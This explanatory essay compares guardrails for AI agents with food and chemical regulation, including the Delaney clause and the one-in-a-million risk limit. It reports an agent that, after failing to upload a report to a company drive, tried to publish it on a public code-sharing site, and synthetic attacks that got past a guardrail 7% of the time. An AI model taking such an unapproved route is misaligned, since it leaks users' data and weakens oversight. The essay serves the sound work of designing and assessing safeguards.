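# Setting acceptable risk thresholds for automated refusal of dangerous AI actions

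## What a guardrail decides and what regulators mean by acceptable risk

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps by sending instructions to other software. A guardrail is a second program that checks each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it before the agent carries it out. A guardrail cannot predict with certainty which actions will do harm, so the operator (the company or person running the service) has to decide how much risk to accept. Regulators of food, chemicals and industrial hazards have made similar decisions since the 1950s, about additives that might cause cancer and solvents in factory air. Operators can learn from that experience, but they should apply it with care because an agent, unlike a food additive, can try another route when it is blocked.

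### How an agent acts and how a guardrail checks it

An agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "run this command", "send this message" or "transfer this sum". When the language model writes out a request for a tool, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists modifying files, sending messages, disclosing sensitive information and executing transactions among the things agents can now do this way. When a chatbot writes something harmful, a person still has to act on it, but with an agent there may be no such person. The guardrail checks the agent's request before the software executes it.

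Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, illustrates the usual sequence. The agent works inside a sandbox, a confined part of the computer where it can read files, edit some of them and run routine commands. It must request approval to go beyond the sandbox, such as to reach a blocked network address or edit a file elsewhere. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setup in which the request goes to a reviewer, another language model whose only job is to judge that action. The reviewer receives a compact record of the conversation, the relevant tool results and the exact action proposed, and it returns a decision with a reason. If it approves, the action runs; if it denies, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row end the agent's turn.

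Most actions never reach the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. After these denials, the agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask in three.

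Until recently, a person reviewed actions by clicking "approve", and people are not very good at this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the company's guardrail blocked 89% of the same commands.

### The basic rule, and what most guardrails return instead

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability p that a candidate action will lead to harm. It blocks the action if p is greater than a cut-off c and allows it otherwise. An action with p at 2% would be blocked if c were 1% but allowed if c were 5%, so changing the cut-off can change the decision without any new information about the action. The guardrail would also handle vague safety instructions by considering their plausible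 readings and estimating the probability that the action violates at least one reading.

A probability doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. The international food code, in FAO's *Definitions for the Purposes of the Codex Alimentarius*, defines risk as a function of both the probability of an adverse health effect and its severity, and the same holds for agents. A 2% chance of deleting a company's customer database is a reason to stop, while the same chance of overwriting a scratch file is a nuisance. Each cut-off therefore needs a stated severity of harm, and an operator who worries about several severities will need several cut-offs.

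A more awkward problem is that most deployed guardrails return a verdict or a score, not a tested probability. OpenAI's reviewer approves or denies actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes risk only in categories, saying that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Research systems are much the same. Zheng and colleagues' guardrail labels an action safe or unsafe, and the one in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) passes a tool call, blocks it or sends back corrective feedback.

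Developers can usually extract a numerical score from such a system, for example from the relative weight the language model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe" when it produces its label. The score can be treated as a probability only if someone has checked that, among actions scored at 2%, about 2% turn out to be harmful. Statisticians call this agreement calibration, and guard models often lack it. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration in models that screen text, not agent actions, and found that the stated confidence of one of them, Qwen3Guard, differed from its observed accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. An error that size makes a cut-off of 1% close to meaningless. A standard statistical correction can help. In *NEXUS* (2026), a research guardrail for agents that use tools, it reduced the calibration error about 6.5-fold, though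 on a small set of synthetic cases.

A guardrail without probabilities still has a cut-off of sorts, set by the wording of its instructions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage of Anthropic's guardrail is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". This makes it stricter, but the instruction contains no figure for the remaining risk, so the operator can find that out only by testing.

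### Two kinds of error

Suppose an agent service runs 1 million sessions a year and its guardrail checks 100 actions in each, for a total of 100 million actions. Of these, 10,000, or 1 in every 10,000, would cause serious harm if allowed. The operator's harm budget, which is the maximum number of harms of a given severity it will accept over a stated period, is 10 serious harms a year. To stay within that budget, the guardrail must stop at least 9,990 of the 10,000 dangerous actions.

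A guardrail can make two kinds of error. A miss is a dangerous action that it lets through, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. A false block is a harmless action that it stops, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Here the miss rate is calculated over 10,000 dangerous actions and the false-block rate over 99,990,000 harmless ones, so even a very low false-block rate can produce a large number of false blocks.

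The two errors are linked because some dangerous actions look like harmless ones. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of a project's code. The agent drew up a list and tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The same command would have been fine if the user had named those shared branches. A guardrail that cannot tell the two situations apart will give them similar values of p. If c is above both values, both deletions run, and if it is below both, neither does. So for a given guardrail, lowering c never increases misses and never reduces false blocks.

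The table applies Anthropic's measured error rates to the invented service. Anthropic's guardrail has a fast, cautious first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks the actions the first one flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage raised misses to 17% and cut false blocks to 0.4%. The top and bottom rows show two trivial guardrails.

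| Guardrail setting | Dangerous actions let through (of 10,000) | Harmless actions blocked (of 99,990,000) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allow everything | 10,000 | 0 |
| Both stages | 1,700 | about 400,000 |
| Cautious first stage only | 660 | about 8,500,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 99,990,000 |

These counts are only illustrative, because the miss rates come from 52 real cases and Anthropic's employees differ from the customers of an invented service. Using the first stage alone instead of both stages stops another 1,040 dangerous actions but blocks another 8.1 million harmless ones, or roughly 7,800 needless blocks for each additional harm averted. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much disruption a needless block causes. If the agent tries again another way, the delay may be a few seconds, and 7,800 such delays might well be worth accepting to save a customer database. If each block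 halts an urgent job, they probably aren't. Neither setting comes anywhere near the budget of 10.

Two guardrails built on the same language model can strike this balance quite differently. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails on 324 proposed computer actions that people had labelled. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, caught 48% of the unsafe actions with the paper's own instructions, and 77% of the actions it called unsafe really were. In a set-up from other researchers, it caught 21% of the unsafe actions, and 82% of those it called unsafe really were. The paper also tested an agent on 45 complete tasks, first without a guardrail and then with its strongest one. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted a run that had been safe without it.

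The trade-off between the two errors applies only to a given guardrail. A better one can reduce both by separating dangerous from harmless actions more accurately. Zheng and colleagues trained a guardrail on pairs of safe and unsafe actions that shared the same history up to the risky step. In tests with simulated attacks, it cut the attackers' average success rate by 77.3% compared with no guardrail, while the agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points. When they adjusted the training to stop the guardrail from blocking too much, they still faced a trade-off, but a very favorable one, as ordinary performance rose by up to 6.7 points and the attackers' success rate rose by 0.3.

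### The risk limit, the cut-off and a third threshold

The harm budget of 10 is a risk limit, while the cut-off c is a program setting chosen to keep the service within that limit. A risk limit is the most risk that a regulator or operator declares acceptable, whether per person, per year, per lifetime or per system. It is a judgement about what is tolerable, and stating it requires no knowledge of software. Someone has to work out the right cut-off, which changes with the circumstances. Suppose the invented service has a guardrail with a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, so that 10 harms get through in a year. If the number of dangerous proposals doubles, the same cut-off lets through 20, and the operator needs a different one to stay within the budget of 10.

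Some recent systems separate the choice of an acceptable risk from the calculation of a cut-off. In *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, the user first sets a budget, such as harm from no more than 1% of the actions the agent carries out without asking. The system then uses a set of labelled past actions to find the most permissive score cut-off that stays within the budget. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the user also specifies a risk level, and the method calculates a cut-off from it. Neither method assesses whether the user's chosen limit is sensible.

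The numerical value of a cut-off can also be a poor guide to its effect. *NEXUS* uses two cut-offs on its risk score. In its developers' tests, settings of 0.30 and 0.10 scored the same as settings of 0.75 and 0.70 on a standard measure that combines missed and false detections, although one pair looks far more permissive than the other. The score played only a supporting part in that system, which must partly explain the result.

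People use the word "threshold" for both risk limits and cut-offs. An "acceptable risk threshold" is normally a risk limit. The threshold in Bengio and colleagues' rule is a cut-off, though they also write that the decision to allow an action should follow "our risk tolerances", which are risk limits. Toxicologists use the word in a third sense, for a dose below which a substance has no effect. An experiment could prove a claim about such a dose wrong, but no experiment could prove that 10 harms a year is the wrong number to tolerate.

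### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Regulators draw a closely related distinction between risk assessment and risk management. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a National Research Council report that regulators came to call the Red Book, defines both terms. Congress had asked for the study, which examined how federal agencies judged health hazards, after controversies over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Risk assessment uses the available facts to work out the health effects of exposure to a hazard. Risk management weighs the possible responses and chooses one in light of engineering, social, economic and political concerns. The council's committee urged agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct, though not isolated from each other.

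Assessment in this scheme has up to four steps. The assessor determines whether a substance causes a given harm, how the probability of harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people actually receive, then combines these findings to describe the risk and its uncertainty. The first, third and fourth steps apply fairly easily to agents. An operator can ask which actions could cause serious harm, how often agents propose them, and how many harms to expect in a year. The second step is harder to apply because an action such as a payment to the wrong account has no dose.

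Estimating p for a proposed action is assessment, settling on 10 harms a year is management, and the cut-off has to draw on both. The committee knew that the two are not perfectly separate. Evidence is incomplete at every step of an assessment, so the assessor has to choose among plausible inferences, such as which mathematical curve to use when extending results from high doses to low ones. Guardrail developers face similar choices when they label their test cases. For example, they have to decide whether deleting a file counts as harm if a backup exists, and such decisions influence every resulting probability estimate.

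The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a policy of reducing cancer-causing substances in workplaces as far as technology allowed. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Callahan and Sexton, 2007) recounts how the Supreme Court struck down the agency's benzene standard in 1980 because the agency had gone straight to managing the risk, without first finding that benzene posed a significant risk at the levels in question. The ruling strongly encouraged agencies to quantify risk.

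Regulators have used three broad approaches to acceptable risk, which require very different amounts of assessment. A numeric limit, such as an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, requires the most, because checking whether a substance meets it means estimating a probability. A guardrail that blocks whenever p > c needs as much data.

A regulator can require a safety margin without estimating how probable harm is at the permitted dose. It takes a dose that had little or no effect in a study and requires that people receive far less. The margin of exposure is a modern version of this approach. The Red Book describes an older one, in which agencies took the "no-observed-effect" dose from short animal studies and applied a safety factor to set the allowed dose.

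Banning a whole class requires the least analysis, because the regulator only has to establish that a substance belongs to the class. The Delaney clause in American food law, for example, barred additives found to cause cancer. In a guardrail, a ban is a rule that blocks certain actions whatever the value of p, so it works even when p is unavailable or badly wrong. Someone still has to define the class correctly, and the guardrail has to recognise the actions that belong to it.

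## Classes of action refused at any level of risk: the record of the Delaney clause

An operator first has to decide which actions the guardrail should block however small the probability of harm. The Delaney clause is the best-documented rule of this kind. Since 1958 it has banned food additives found to cause cancer, however small the risk, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the courts and Congress have been dealing with the results ever since. The clause spared officials from estimating risk, but it left them arguing over which substances it covered. An operator who bans a class of agent actions should expect similar arguments over which actions the ban covers.

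### How the clauses work and why Congress wanted them

The three Delaney clauses are named after James Delaney, the New York congressman behind the first. Congress passed that one in 1958 for food additives, then added one for colours in 1960 and one for drugs given to farm animals later that decade. Their wording differs slightly, but they work the same way. If the FDA finds that a substance induces cancer in people or animals, it must treat the substance as unsafe and refuse to allow it, however little people consume and however unlikely any of them are to get cancer.

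For other hazards, the law allows the FDA to use judgement. The agency can approve a colour that is toxic at high doses if it has convincing evidence that the intended use is reasonably certain to do no harm. It considers how much people are likely to consume, what else in their diet acts the same way, and what safety factor to apply to the animal data.

At the 1960 hearings on colours, Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, made the main case for treating cancer differently. *Public Citizen, et al., Petitioners, v. Dr. Frank Young* (Williams, 1987), an appeals court opinion, quotes much of his testimony. Flemming argued that there was no point in giving officials discretion to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, because nobody knew how to establish one. People already took in some carcinogens that they could not avoid, and he thought this made it more urgent to stop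 adding others deliberately. He also denied that the clause took judgement away from scientists. He said they kept full discretion to decide whether a substance caused cancer in test animals, and lost discretion only where they had no reliable basis for using it. If science later found a way to set safe doses, the department would ask Congress for the power to use it.

The clause's supporters also thought it would sacrifice little of value. Delaney told the hearing that colours had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal", and another member said that consumers would easily get along without the carcinogenic ones. This was slightly too dismissive, since a drug industry witness had explained that colours help patients tell their medicines apart. Still, a rule that ignores benefits is much easier to defend when the benefits are small.

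Opponents objected that some carcinogens probably had safe doses. Several scientists wanted the government to be able to permit minute amounts that a group of experts judged probably harmless. The House committee rejected this proposal as a weakening of the clause. Witnesses also pointed out that eggs, milk and many other ordinary foods contained suspected carcinogens. The 1958 law had already dealt with part of that problem. Its definition of "food additive" excluded substances that experts generally recognise as safe, including many with a long history of common use, and these exemptions did a lot to keep the ban workable.

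### Better detection and the meaning of "none"

In the 1950s, chemists who reported that a food contained none of a substance often meant that it contained less than about one part per million. By the 1970s, they could detect some substances at parts per billion. The Delaney clause set no minimum amount, so better instruments brought more substances under it. Almost anything that touches food leaves a trace in it. Williams discusses *Monsanto v. Kennedy*, a 1979 case about acrylonitrile that seeped from plastic bottles into drinks. The court told the FDA that it could disregard seepage too slight to raise a health concern, but nobody in the case had argued that acrylonitrile caused cancer, so the ruling did not soften the Delaney clause.

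Congress had written the rule with a short list of carcinogens in mind, but the list was also growing. The cosmetics industry told the court in the 1987 case that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, and that by 1978 they knew of 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

Farmers used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone and known carcinogen, to fatten cattle. In 1962 Congress made an exception to the Delaney clause, allowing carcinogenic animal drugs if an officially approved test found no residue in the meat. A crude test would find no residue in almost any meat, so the scope of the exception depended on how sensitive the test had to be. The FDA eventually set the required sensitivity by cancer risk. Tests had to detect residues that would pose a lifetime risk of one in a million. Better tests found DES in beef liver in the early 1970s,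 and the FDA ended its use in cattle in 1979.

The FDA also had to decide whether the clause covered impurities. The cosmetic dye Green No. 5 contained traces of p-toluidine, a chemical left over from manufacturing that causes cancer in animals when tested alone. The dye as a whole did not cause cancer in the FDA's tests, so the agency concluded that the clause did not apply and assessed the impurity under the ordinary safety standard. It estimated that users would be exposed to at most 50 nanograms a day on average, and that this carried a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 30 million by one method and 1 in 300 million by another. The 6th Circuit upheld the FDA's approval of the dye in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), accepting the agency's view that Congress had meant the clause to cover the additive and not each of its ingredients.

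The ruling follows the wording of the law but is harder to justify scientifically. If a carcinogen has no safe dose, mixing it into a dye does not make it safe, as Williams later acknowledged. Green No. 5 passed partly because a test on a limited number of rats cannot detect an effect that small. Whether the dye belonged to the banned class therefore depended on the test's statistical power as well as on what the dye contained.

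### Two dyes with tiny estimated risks

In 1986 the FDA tried to create an exception for negligible risks. It had found that two more cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, caused cancer in laboratory animals, and it approved them anyway. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The agency called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and relied on the doctrine that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

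These are risks to one person. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced them, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01 from the orange dye and 27 from the red one. The panel had used cautious assumptions, so the real figures were probably lower. Even so, 27 cancers is not obviously trivial, and the two dyes differed more than the FDA's description implied.

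The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. Williams, writing for the court, accepted that the risks were trivial and said that the dyes would qualify for an exception if the law had one, but the court found, "with some reluctance", that it did not. The text was strict, the neighbouring provision on other hazards was flexible, and the House committee had considered and rejected almost exactly what the FDA now wanted. Williams thought Congress's choice of a strict rule made some sense in 1960, because people feared cancer, losing a few colours seemed to matter little, and Congress could correct any mistake.

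The court also noted that the ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer that cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million may switch to a dye that is toxic but not carcinogenic, with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The ordinary standard allows the second dye, so the ban would have doubled the risk. As far as the court could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress.

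While the case was under way, the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a legal term with room for judgement, so a dye could cause tumours in rats without "inducing cancer" under the clause. The court rejected this as the same exception under a different name. The FDA's attempt is understandable, because an agency that cannot change the consequences of a finding has a strong reason to reconsider the finding itself.

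### Pesticides and the law of 1996

The most useful evidence on whether a ban reduces risk comes from pesticides. The Delaney clause applied to a pesticide when its residues in a processed food exceeded the level allowed in the raw crop. Tomato paste might fall under the clause, for example, while fresh tomatoes came under a standard that weighed risks against benefits. The National Research Council examined this arrangement in its 1987 study *Regulating Pesticides in Food: The Delaney Paradox*. The paradox was that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while farmers went on using an older and more dangerous one.

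The council's committee estimated the cancer risk from 28 pesticides and compared several possible rules. A uniform limit of one in a million, applied to raw and processed food alike, would have removed about 98% of the estimated risk. A zero-risk rule for all food would have removed all of it, a gain of only about 2%. A zero-risk rule confined to processed foods and the crops they came from would have removed only about half. These estimates rested on rough assumptions about residues and diets, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But a strict rule with a narrow scope can still leave more risk than a looser rule with a broad one, because it cannot reduce risks outside its scope.

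The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, tried to apply a negligible-risk exception and lost in court in 1992, much as the FDA had. It then had to enforce the clause, and EPA's *Revocation of Pesticide Food Additive Regulations* (1996) cancelled 13 permissions for residues in food because they violated it. A few months later, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a reasonable certainty of no harm for both raw and processed food. This was roughly the correction by Congress that Flemming had promised 36 years earlier, but it covered only pesticides.

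### Red No. 3 and the solvents

The clause still governs additives and colours. In January 2025 the FDA announced that it would end the use of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines, in response to a 2022 petition (FDA, 2025). The full order is unusual because the agency explains at length that the dye is safe (Federal Register, 2025).

High doses of Red No. 3 cause thyroid tumours in male rats, apparently by raising a hormone to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Studies found no such effect in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The FDA estimated the highest human exposure at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while the dose with no relevant effect in male rats was 35.8 milligrams. It reported a 210-fold margin between them, although its two figures give a margin of about 143-fold. The agency concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of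 reasonable certainty of no harm, but it revoked permission to use the dye "as a matter of law" because the tumours in male rats were enough to trigger the Delaney clause.

Flemming's argument does not fit this dye well. In 1960 nobody could name a safe dose of a carcinogen, but for this dye the FDA knew of a dose that had no effect in the most sensitive animals, and it had a plausible explanation for the tumours. The ban probably prevented few cancers, if any, but it also took away little of value, because the dye was used only to colour things red.

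The FDA had already concluded in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, and had stopped its use in cosmetics. Yet the permission to use it in food, which dated from 1969, stayed in force for another 35 years, until campaigners petitioned. The clause left the agency no choice about what to do after such a finding, but a permission could stay in force for decades because nobody had made the agency act. Manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to stop using the dye in food, and a year longer for medicines.

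The newest use of the clause depends on the same distinction as the Green No. 5 decision. On November 9, 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that it was revoking the use of methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. It acted under the Delaney clause because the solvent causes cancer in laboratory animals. On the same day it revoked the use of methylene chloride and two other solvents in making three plant-based colours, annatto extract, paprika oleoresin and turmeric oleoresin, but there the reason was that a trade association had shown that the industry no longer used the solvents.

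Environmental groups had petitioned the FDA to remove all three solvents under the clause, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). The FDA refused to apply it to the solvents used in manufacturing because any residue would be an impurity, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 9, 2026* (2026), a digest that software compiles from government records. The ban therefore covers methylene chloride used in an ink but not residue left over from making a dye. *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports consumer groups' complaint that such technicalities still allow carcinogens in food. In this case the result was the same for all three solvents, but the distinction might have kept them in use if the industry had still wanted them.

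### Hard denies in Claude Code

Anthropic has built a similar ban, which it calls a "hard deny", into the guardrail of its coding agent, Claude Code. It designed the guardrail never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own rules, which apply even when one of their users asks for a banned action.

The guardrail still has to determine whether an action is exfiltration, which can be difficult. Programmers routinely use the command "git push" to upload code to a shared server. This is normal if the code goes to the team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one. Anthropic's guardrail therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one internal incident, the agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but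 the guardrail stopped it. The agent's alternative was much worse than its original plan, as when a manufacturer replaces a banned dye with a more dangerous permitted one, although the agent did not need a new product to make the switch.

The FDA has an easier job in one respect, because it makes its finding once for each substance, based on animal studies that take years, and companies can challenge the finding in writing. A guardrail has to judge every action within seconds, and sometimes an attacker has disguised the action. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's guardrail with synthetic attacks that included data theft. Even after improvements, the guardrail missed 7% of the attacks. They were built to defeat it, so the figure may be a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does show that a guardrail with a rule never to approve a class of action can still approve some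 of those actions.

How often the guardrail misclassifies an action depends partly on how broadly the operator defines the banned class. Suppose agents in the invented service send 1 million files a year outside the customer's company, and 2,000 of these transfers are harmful leaks. A narrow ban covers only leaks, so the guardrail has to detect them. If it misses 7%, 140 leaks get out, which is 14 times the harm budget of 10 before counting any other kind of harm. A wide ban covers every outside transfer, and ordinary software can enforce it by comparing each destination with a list of the company's own servers. If the list is right, no leaks get out, but the service also refuses 998,000 harmless transfers.

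The operator can work out how much the wide ban costs for each leak it prevents. If the narrow ban wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless transfers, the comparison is:

extra needless refusals per leak prevented = 998,000 × (1 − 0.004) ÷ (2,000 × 0.07) ≈ 7,100

That is probably too many for a service whose customers send files to outsiders as part of their work. Now suppose that 99% of the harmless transfers, and none of the leaks, go to a few known partners. If the operator exempts those partners from the wide ban and applies only the ordinary check to transfers sent to them, the figure drops to about 71, which most companies would accept to protect their secrets. The exemption serves the same purpose as the one for generally recognised foods in the 1958 law. It also creates the same risk, because a leak sent to an exempt partner escapes the ban.

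The Delaney clause is a wide ban in this sense. People care whether an additive will give them cancer at the amounts they eat, but this is very hard to establish. It is much easier to test whether the additive causes tumours in some animal at some dose, so Congress used that test to define the banned class. Such a class inevitably includes some harmless additives, and Red No. 3 is one of them.

### When a ban suits, and how a bad one shows

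A ban makes most sense when the harm cannot be undone, because case-by-case judgement will let some harms through, and an operator can learn from a mistake only if the customer survives it. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup. It cannot recall a leaked password from everyone who has read it, but it can change the password, so even then the case for a ban depends on the details.

Software also has to be able to check whether an action crosses the boundary, as it could with "Never send files to an address outside this list." To apply a rule such as "Never take a reckless action," the guardrail would first have to estimate the risk, which the ban was meant to avoid. The FDA's exception for trivial risks had this defect. Williams observed that it saved the agency no effort, since the agency had to carry out the animal tests and a full risk assessment before it could call a risk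 trivial.

Easy alternatives matter as much as clear boundaries. Congress could ban colours without much worry because food doesn't need them. An agent that cannot publish a report on a public site can leave it on an internal drive or ask the user, and loses a few minutes. If the ban blocks the only way to do a legitimate job, users will look for a way round it. Claude Code deliberately lets users switch the guardrail off or run the command by hand. Both options are reasonable, since the user is then taking responsibility, but switching the guardrail off also removes every other protection. Before Anthropic made the guardrail the default, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, apparently mostly because users were tired of being asked. A badly drawn ban could push people back to that mode.

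The Delaney record suggests that the clearest sign of a bad ban is that the people enforcing it think the banned thing is safe, as the FDA did with Red No. 3. An operator can check for this by taking a random sample of refused actions and having someone who knows the circumstances judge what would have happened. An operator who adopts a wide ban accepts in advance that it will refuse many harmless actions, so a high share of them is a problem only when the refusals have worse consequences than expected or when the sample contains almost no actions that would have caused the kind of harm the ban was meant to prevent.

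Another sign is a growing number of disputes over the rule's wording. Engineers who ask whether a log file counts as "data" or a contractor's server counts as "outside" are probably trying to avoid a result they cannot challenge under the rule. The operator would do better to ask directly whether the result is right. Better detection will cause some of these disputes. A ban on sending out "any confidential information" may be workable while the guardrail can detect only passwords and customer records, but once a later version also detects project names and staff initials, the same ban will cover half of the company's email. The operator can avoid this by naming the types of information in the rule, much as Congress tied its exception for animal drugs to an approved test, and by rechecking refusals whenever the guardrail's model changes.

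Harm that has moved to another route is the hardest failure to see. Records of refused transfers will show a ban on public uploads working perfectly even if agents have begun to paste the same secrets into emails. Similarly, enforcing the clause on processed food did nothing about residues in fresh food. The operator has to count leaks by every route, including those the ban does not cover, and compare the total with that from before the ban.

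## Choosing a numeric risk limit: how one in a million was set and used

A ban covers only the classes of action that an operator will always refuse. For everything else the operator needs a risk limit, and the best-known figure is one in a million. The FDA adopted it in 1977 for traces of cancer-causing drugs in meat, as a compromise between caution and keeping useful drugs on the market. Other agencies, and sometimes the FDA itself, have accepted risks hundreds or thousands of times higher. An operator can learn a good deal from how regulators arranged their limits but has no reason to use the same number.

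### From 1 in 100 million to one in a million

*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces the one-in-a-million figure to a food scare in 1959. Shortly before Thanksgiving that year, small amounts of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in American cranberries, and Flemming advised people not to buy any. His department asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and at what doses. The institute's director then asked Nathan Mantel, a statistician there, how many laboratory animals it would take to show that a substance was safe.

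Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *'Safety' Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that no experiment could show a dose to be absolutely safe. An experiment can show, with some confidence, that the risk is below a chosen level, so someone has to choose the level first. They suggested treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety". Nobody could measure such a small risk directly, so they fitted a curve to the results from high doses and extended it down to the dose at which the risk reached 1 in 100 million. They asked for 99% statistical assurance and gave the curve a shallow slope so that it would tend to overstate the risk at low doses.

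Mantel and Bryan described the target, the assurance level and the slope as arbitrary. Asked years later how he had chosen the target of 1 in 100 million, Mantel answered, "We just pulled it out of a hat." These arbitrary choices weaken the paper less than they might seem to, because it presented a method that works with any target.

The FDA needed a target for how sensitive a test for "no residue" of drugs such as DES had to be. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks, 2019), a memoir by a scientist who worked at the agency in the 1970s, explains that if the limit were whatever chemists could detect, a potent carcinogen might be allowed at a higher level than a weak one because it was harder to detect. The FDA decided to start from an acceptable risk instead.

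In a Federal Register proposal of July 19, 1973, the FDA adopted Mantel and Bryan's method and their risk limit of 1 in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". In the final rule of February 22, 1977, it raised the acceptable risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. The agency considered this "of insignificant public health concern", and noted that the average American had a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a motor accident each year. Over a 70-year life, that is about 1 in 57.

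Rodricks credits the new figure to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel, who proposed it after long discussions with the agency's scientists. Hutt preferred to call the resulting dose "safe", and used to say that the FDA did not permit added carcinogens that were only "virtually" safe. Rodricks says the choice of figure was a matter of policy, not science.

When the FDA proposed the rule again on March 20, 1979, it explained why it had chosen a limit of 1 in 1 million. Many people had commented that 1 in 100 million was needlessly strict, and the agency agreed that it restricted useful products for little gain in public health. It wrote that the acceptable risk should be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer, so that companies could use the drugs and additives Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million.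 The FDA found it "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and took the more cautious figure.

The agency's two criteria do not determine a number, because they do not define a significant increase. If all of the roughly 225 million Americans in 1979 had eaten the maximum residue for life, a limit of one in a million would have meant at most 225 cancers over their lifetimes, or about 3 a year. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would have meant up to 22,500, or about 320 a year. Few people would have eaten that much, and the method was meant to overstate the risk, but the officials' hesitation over the looser limit is understandable.

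The one-in-a-million figure became the working definition of "no residue" because the FDA, by its own admission, could never conclude that no trace of a drug would remain. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987). The original limit applied to the laboratory animals, whose lifetime risk could not exceed one in a million. In December 2010, the FDA proposed in the Federal Register to loosen this limit. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the final version made "no significant increase" in the risk to human consumers the main requirement and one in a million the secondary one. The change allows the FDA to consider drugs that cause cancer in animals but not in people, a distinction that the Delaney clause did not let it make for Red No. 3.

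### How the number spread, and where it did not

In 1991 Kelly, a toxicology consultant, asked officials at the FDA, the EPA, the White House and many other bodies where the one-in-a-million limit came from. None of them knew or could produce a document explaining it. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another assumed people chose it because it "sounded like such a nice phrase". Someone at a federal agency replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." The FDA had published its reasons twelve years earlier, but the people using the number had never seen them.

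Kelly's main complaint was that agencies had changed the number's meaning. The FDA had meant it as "essentially zero", a level below which regulators could ignore the risk. Hazardous waste site officials then treated it as the maximum acceptable risk. Kelly compared this to setting the highway speed limit at one mile an hour because a car moving at that speed is practically standing still.

Kelly wanted cheaper clean-ups and sometimes overstates the case. For example, Kelly complains that only two people commented on the FDA's proposal, while the FDA mentioned "many comments" on its 1973 figure. They may have been counting different rounds of comment. But Kelly's complaint about the changed meaning is a good one, because a risk too large to ignore may still be small enough to accept. EPA recognised this in its 1990 plan for hazardous waste sites, which used one in a million as a "point of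 departure" and treated anything up to 1 in 10,000 as generally acceptable.

Many agencies outside hazardous waste never adopted the one-in-a-million limit. The National Research Council's *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* (2004) collected the figures below. The radiation figure is annual, so it has to be multiplied by about 70 to compare it with the others.

| What the limit covers | Cancer risk accepted | Approximate lifetime risk |
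|---|---|---:|
| Drug residues in meat (FDA) | 1 in 1 million per lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Drinking water (World Health Organization) | 1 in 100,000 per lifetime | 1 in 100,000 |
| PCBs, an industrial pollutant, in fish (FDA) | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 10,000 |
| Radiation to the public (proposal by a US advisory body) | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,400 |
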